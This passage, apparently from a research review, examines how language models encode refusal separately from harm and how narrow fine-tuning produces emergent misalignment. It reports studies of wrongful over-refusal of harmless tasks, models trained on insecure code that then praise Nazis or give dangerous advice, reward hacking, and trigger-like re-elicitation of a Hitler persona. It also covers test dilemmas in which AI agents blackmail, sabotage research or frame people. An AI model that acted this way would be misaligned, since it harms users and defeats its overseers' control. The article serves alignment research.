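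This affects the directions of the refusals less. Maskey and colleagues computed a direction for Llama's wrong refusals by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests it answered from the average for harmless requests it refused. They computed a general refusal direction in the same way, using the requests it rightly refused. At layer 17, the cosine between the two directions was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees, so the direction for wrong refusals partly overlapped with the general one but differed from it considerably.

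The direction of wrong refusals also varied from task to task, but all 48 wrong refusals in the original data came from just two tasks, sentiment judgment (20) and translation (28). The researchers therefore extended the study to 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts, which produced 233 wrong refusals. How much a harmless task protected a request from refusal varied widely. Llama wrongly refused 37% of the translation requests and 24% of the requests for keywords, but under 2% of the requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

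The researchers needed more directions to account for 80% of the variation in the activations for wrong refusals than for right ones. They also calculated how much of the set of task-specific directions a single direction could capture, and repeated this on two other models.

| Model | Wrong refusals captured by one direction | Right refusals captured by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
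| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The difference is large only in Llama. In the comparison across models, the cosine between wrong and right refusals was also higher, at 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma. Gemma's cosine corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so its wrong refusals are barely distinct from its right ones. Maskey and colleagues accept that their conclusion about wrong refusals is well supported only for Llama.

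They also trained a probe to distinguish wrong refusals from right ones, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They warn that it may have detected differences in wording, because the harmful instructions used different vocabulary and came from different datasets. The accuracy at the first layer supports this suspicion, since a model has barely begun to process a request there. Maskey and colleagues also found that altering refusals by intervening on a model's activations affected right and wrong refusals unequally.

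### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

None of these measurements shows whether Llama represented the translation as harmful. That requires a measure of harmfulness that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such a measure in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last word or word piece of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt. Chat models have a few fixed markers between these two positions, which close the user's turn.

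Researchers first located two groups of typical cases: harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes were closer to.

| The model's mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Answered a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

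At the end of the request, the activations reflected how harmful it really was, and a few markers later they reflected what the model was about to do. This is good evidence that the models often judged a request harmless and refused it anyway. Wording is a less likely explanation here than in Maskey's study, because harmless requests that models refuse tend to sound harmful. If the activations had been grouped by alarming words, these requests would have been grouped with the harmful ones.

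Zhao and colleagues then derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They described a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

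The switch to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a direction that only produced refusals wouldn't produce "Certainly". The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction could have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of its judgement about the cake. On the LessWrong page for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the model was refusing or just answering the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to produce words of refusal, which can include "No".

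Son and colleagues found that models use similar directions when they refuse harmful requests and when they decline questions they can't answer. This would fit a refusal signal that is partly independent of harm. If a model's refusal signal can differ from its judgement of harm, training could try to connect the two. *HARC* (2026) does this, mainly to make models safer against harmful requests. Whether it also reduces over-refusal would depend on how often the model's judgement is right.

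Maskey and colleagues seem to contradict part of this. At the end of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues found the activations for wrongly refused requests among those for other refused requests, but Maskey and colleagues found them among those for answered requests. Much of the difference is probably due to the task instructions. Maskey and colleagues wrapped each text in an instruction that made requests for the same task look alike, while Zhao and colleagues used direct requests.

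For direct requests in the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, a misapplied refusal is the better explanation. For translation and similar tasks, both explanations remain possible. The low cosine in Llama suggests that its mistaken refusals aren't just weaker versions of its correct ones, but the high cosine in Gemma is what we would expect if Gemma represented the translation as harmful. Neither study tested the 2026 models that refuse almost nothing in XSTest.

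A model's correct judgement that a request is harmless does not show how the model stores the exception. The harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it probably reflects a judgement about the whole request. Researchers could adapt the interaction test to distinguish an override from a graded boundary. They would pair a violent sentence and a peaceful one with each of two instructions, to translate the sentence or to act on it. If the model uses an override, violence should raise the harmfulness score much less when the instruction is to translate than when it is to act.

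## What happens when fine-tuning teaches an exception

A model fine-tuned on examples in which it breaks a rule in one kind of case may learn a narrow exception for those cases, or it may learn a looser rule that permits the same behavior in many others. It may also learn to act like a character who doesn't care about rules. Safety training can likewise affect more cases than developers intend. For example, a model trained to refuse help with stealing from a filing cabinet may also refuse to help someone open one legally.

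### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary Python requests with code containing security flaws. The users in the training data hadn't asked for flaws, and the replies didn't warn of them. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against its users' interests and its developers' intentions. In a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

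Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither model showed broad misbehaviour. The classroom control resembles the comparison between the surgeon and the mugger, because the code is the same and only the other person's agreement differs.

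Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom examples caused no harm because they make sense without assuming bad intentions. Giving users flawed code without telling them suggests that the assistant is willing to harm them, but this is less likely if they asked for it. On this reading, the stated reason made the flawed code an exception rather than a violation. But users in the control both asked for flawed code and gave a good purpose, so the request alone may have been enough to prevent the harm.

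A model that had learned an exception for teachers would write insecure code for a class and secure code for everyone else. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave new coding tasks to models trained on the classroom data. These models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose. Apparently, the stated purpose kept the training from causing other kinds of misbehaviour but did not confine the insecure code to classrooms.

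Training data that justified insecure code as material for a class didn't completely stop misalignment from spreading to other topics. When Dubiński and colleagues put unrelated questions to GPT-4.1 models trained on this data, almost none of the answers were misaligned. When they added that the user was preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, then, the phrase that had justified the insecure code became a cue for misbehaving in other ways, which isn't how a principled exception should work.

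### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A simplified calculation shows how training on one kind of case can affect others. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by b on every request and by a further c on coding requests. To fit the training data, the total rise on coding requests has to be 4:

b + c = 4

Suppose fine-tuning adds b to the log-odds of misbehaving on every request and a further c on coding requests, and that fitting the training data requires b + c = 4. A narrow exception would have b = 0 and c = 4. But every training example is a coding request, so each training step raises b and c by the same amount, and training ends at b = c = 2. This is also the smallest change that fits the data, as measured by b² + c², which is 8 here and 16 for the narrow exception. If the log-odds started at −4, the probability of misbehaving would rise from 2% to 50% on coding requests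 and from 2% to 12% on all other requests.

Adding harmless examples on other subjects pushes b back towards zero, so most of the rise has to come from c. The model then looks safe until somebody asks it about code. Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar split between an unconditional and a conditional component, and their experiments with GPT-4o show this pattern.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts that resemble coding |
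|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |

Including a small share of harmless conversations in the training data was enough to hide the misbehaviour from ordinary tests. But even with a large share, the model still misbehaved on coding prompts about a third as often as before. Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better, leaving a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, all from two of the eight test questions.

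Another of their datasets contains an exception with an exact boundary. The model learned to write recipes that included a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. The exception is arbitrary, because nothing about fish makes poison acceptable. A model that learned it exactly would poison fish dishes and behave well otherwise. When poisoned fish dishes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 0% when the same questions didn't mention fishing or the maritime industry.

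These are low rates on selected questions, but they show that the behaviour spread in two ways. The model misbehaved on questions about the sea, not just fish recipes, and its misconduct went beyond poisoning. By analogy, a model trained on stories in which surgeons rightly cut patients might become more tolerant of anything that happens in a hospital, including operating on a patient who refused.

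The calculation doesn't explain why insecure code and praise for Nazis should count as the same misbehaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for an answer inside models in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). As Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. A narrow solution is therefore possible, but ordinary training tends not to find it. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier report by Soligo and Turner's group for the idea that the general solution may be more stable. It could also be more efficient, as in the calculation, meaning that a smaller change to the model fits the training data equally well.

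*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers separate behavioural evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one training subject. None improved the model's behaviour on other subjects without fitting the training data less well.

The internal result concerns two possible outcomes of training. It doesn't show that a single model holds both a general rule and an exception to it, which an override would require.

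### Inoculation prompting

If a stated reason can limit the spread, developers might add one to the training data. In inoculation prompting, they begin each training example with an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues first demonstrated this on a harmless problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally taught it both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the calculation, the instruction already supplies much of the required rise of 4, so b and c hardly have to change.

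The instruction works only if the model connects it with the behaviour. An instruction worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of flawed code, did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

The instruction for insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, although the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. This weakens the case that the classroom purpose worked by justifying the code, since calling the assistant evil makes the code, if anything, less excusable. Both instructions may have worked because they make the code expected. Tan and colleagues treat the classroom purpose as a kind of inoculation.

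Anthropic's version comes closer to a real exception. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task properly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that such hacks were allowed reduced the broad misalignment by 75% to 90%. The people the cheating would otherwise deceive had permitted it, much as the patient does. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the permission breaks an association, learned from ordinary text, between cheating and being malicious in general.

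Ordinary safety training on models that had already learned to cheat removed the misalignment in conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation prompting to train its commercial models.

### What brings the behaviour back

A model fine-tuned to make an exception when an instruction permits it may also make that exception when an instruction forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question came in a particular format. They inoculated some models by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without any instruction, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Restoring the training instruction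 raised the inoculated models' rate to nearly 100%, but the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many answers.

The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation produced a much narrower trigger. However, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented marker word, where instructions that negated the marker often still produced misbehaviour. These models apparently learn a condition closer to "this phrase has come up" than to "this is permitted".

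"You write secure code" can also bring back misbehaviour in models inoculated with the "evil assistant" instruction, so similar wording doesn't fully explain the effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal explanation. They compared a model's activations just before it replied, under many different instructions, with its average activation on the training examples. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often an instruction brought back the misbehaviour, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. When the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

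An inoculated model thus seems to misbehave when its internal state is close to the one it was in during training. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which may favour their measure. They also didn't change any activations to see whether the similarity causes the misbehaviour. Their result fits both a case memory and an override, because a case memory works by similarity to the training examples, and the same similarity could equally activate a blocking signal.

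Some kinds of training reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from false answers it had written itself under the inoculation, the instruction later brought back misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Opposite instructions no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including another model's written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that reduction remained when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it, which gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasons themselves seem to explain little of the benefit.

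### A different rule or a different character

A change in the model's character, rather than in its rules, could explain all of these results. A model trained on insecure code might keep its concept of harm and learn to play an assistant who doesn't mind causing it. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training on merely unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Weakening a rule can't easily explain this difference, since an odd taste in music doesn't break one. They propose that the data moved the model away from its usual helpful persona.

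There is also internal evidence for this. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found features for a misaligned persona that control emergent misalignment. They also cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante and colleagues, in which models rated themselves as more harmful after such training and less harmful after further training realigned them. These ratings are hard to reconcile with a change in the concept of harm, because a model that had come to see its conduct as permissible should have kept rating itself as harmless.

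*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Simple erosion would fit the first experiment, but it doesn't explain why the same code did so much less damage in the classroom data, or why some models misbehave only when the prompt resembles their training data. The persona account also needs amending for these models, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts.

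Such a persona could use existing parts of the network. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to switch language when a trigger appeared. The attention heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally represent the output language. If moral exceptions work the same way, researchers may not find a separate module for an exception, even when it has a clear trigger.

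### Teaching reasons

In emergent misalignment, a model generalizes from bad examples to bad behavior in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how to make good examples generalize too. The Anthropic researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time.

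The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on newly generated replies, in which the assistant discussed its ethical reasons more often, reduced it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1%.

A dataset of 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The effect depended mostly on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

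The rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so we can't credit the reasons alone. Training may also have changed the model's persona. Claude behaved worse in the dilemmas when the AI had a different name, and training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These results, like the others in the study, are behavioural.

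The dilemmas also test only whether a model rejects bad exceptions, not whether it accepts good ones. Before the training, a typical reply called blackmail a grey area and then justified it by the importance of the model's goal. Afterwards, the model considered that excuse and rejected it. A model that had just become stricter would do equally well. Experiments that fine-tuned models on people's explanations for bending a policy did test good exceptions, and there the explanations helped GPT-4o more clearly than Gemini.

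Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on teaching reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also found that demonstrations alone transfer badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Teaching reasons improved transfer on their tests, but those tests cover only a small part of what a model may encounter.

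Fine-tuning can transfer well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

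The calculation with b and c suggests one reason why the effects of training on insecure code spread broadly while good behaviour stays narrow. The first experiment with insecure code included no other data to preserve the model's general behaviour. Commercial training mixes many kinds of data, so a lesson can become tied to incidental features that its examples share. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety examples were conversations without tools, and the failures appeared when the model acted as an agent with tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety examples helped, even though none of the examples required using them.

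For the same reason, stories about willing patients may teach a model to approve of hospitals. Matched cases reduce this risk for probes and might also help in fine-tuning, especially if the examples explain why the verdicts differ.
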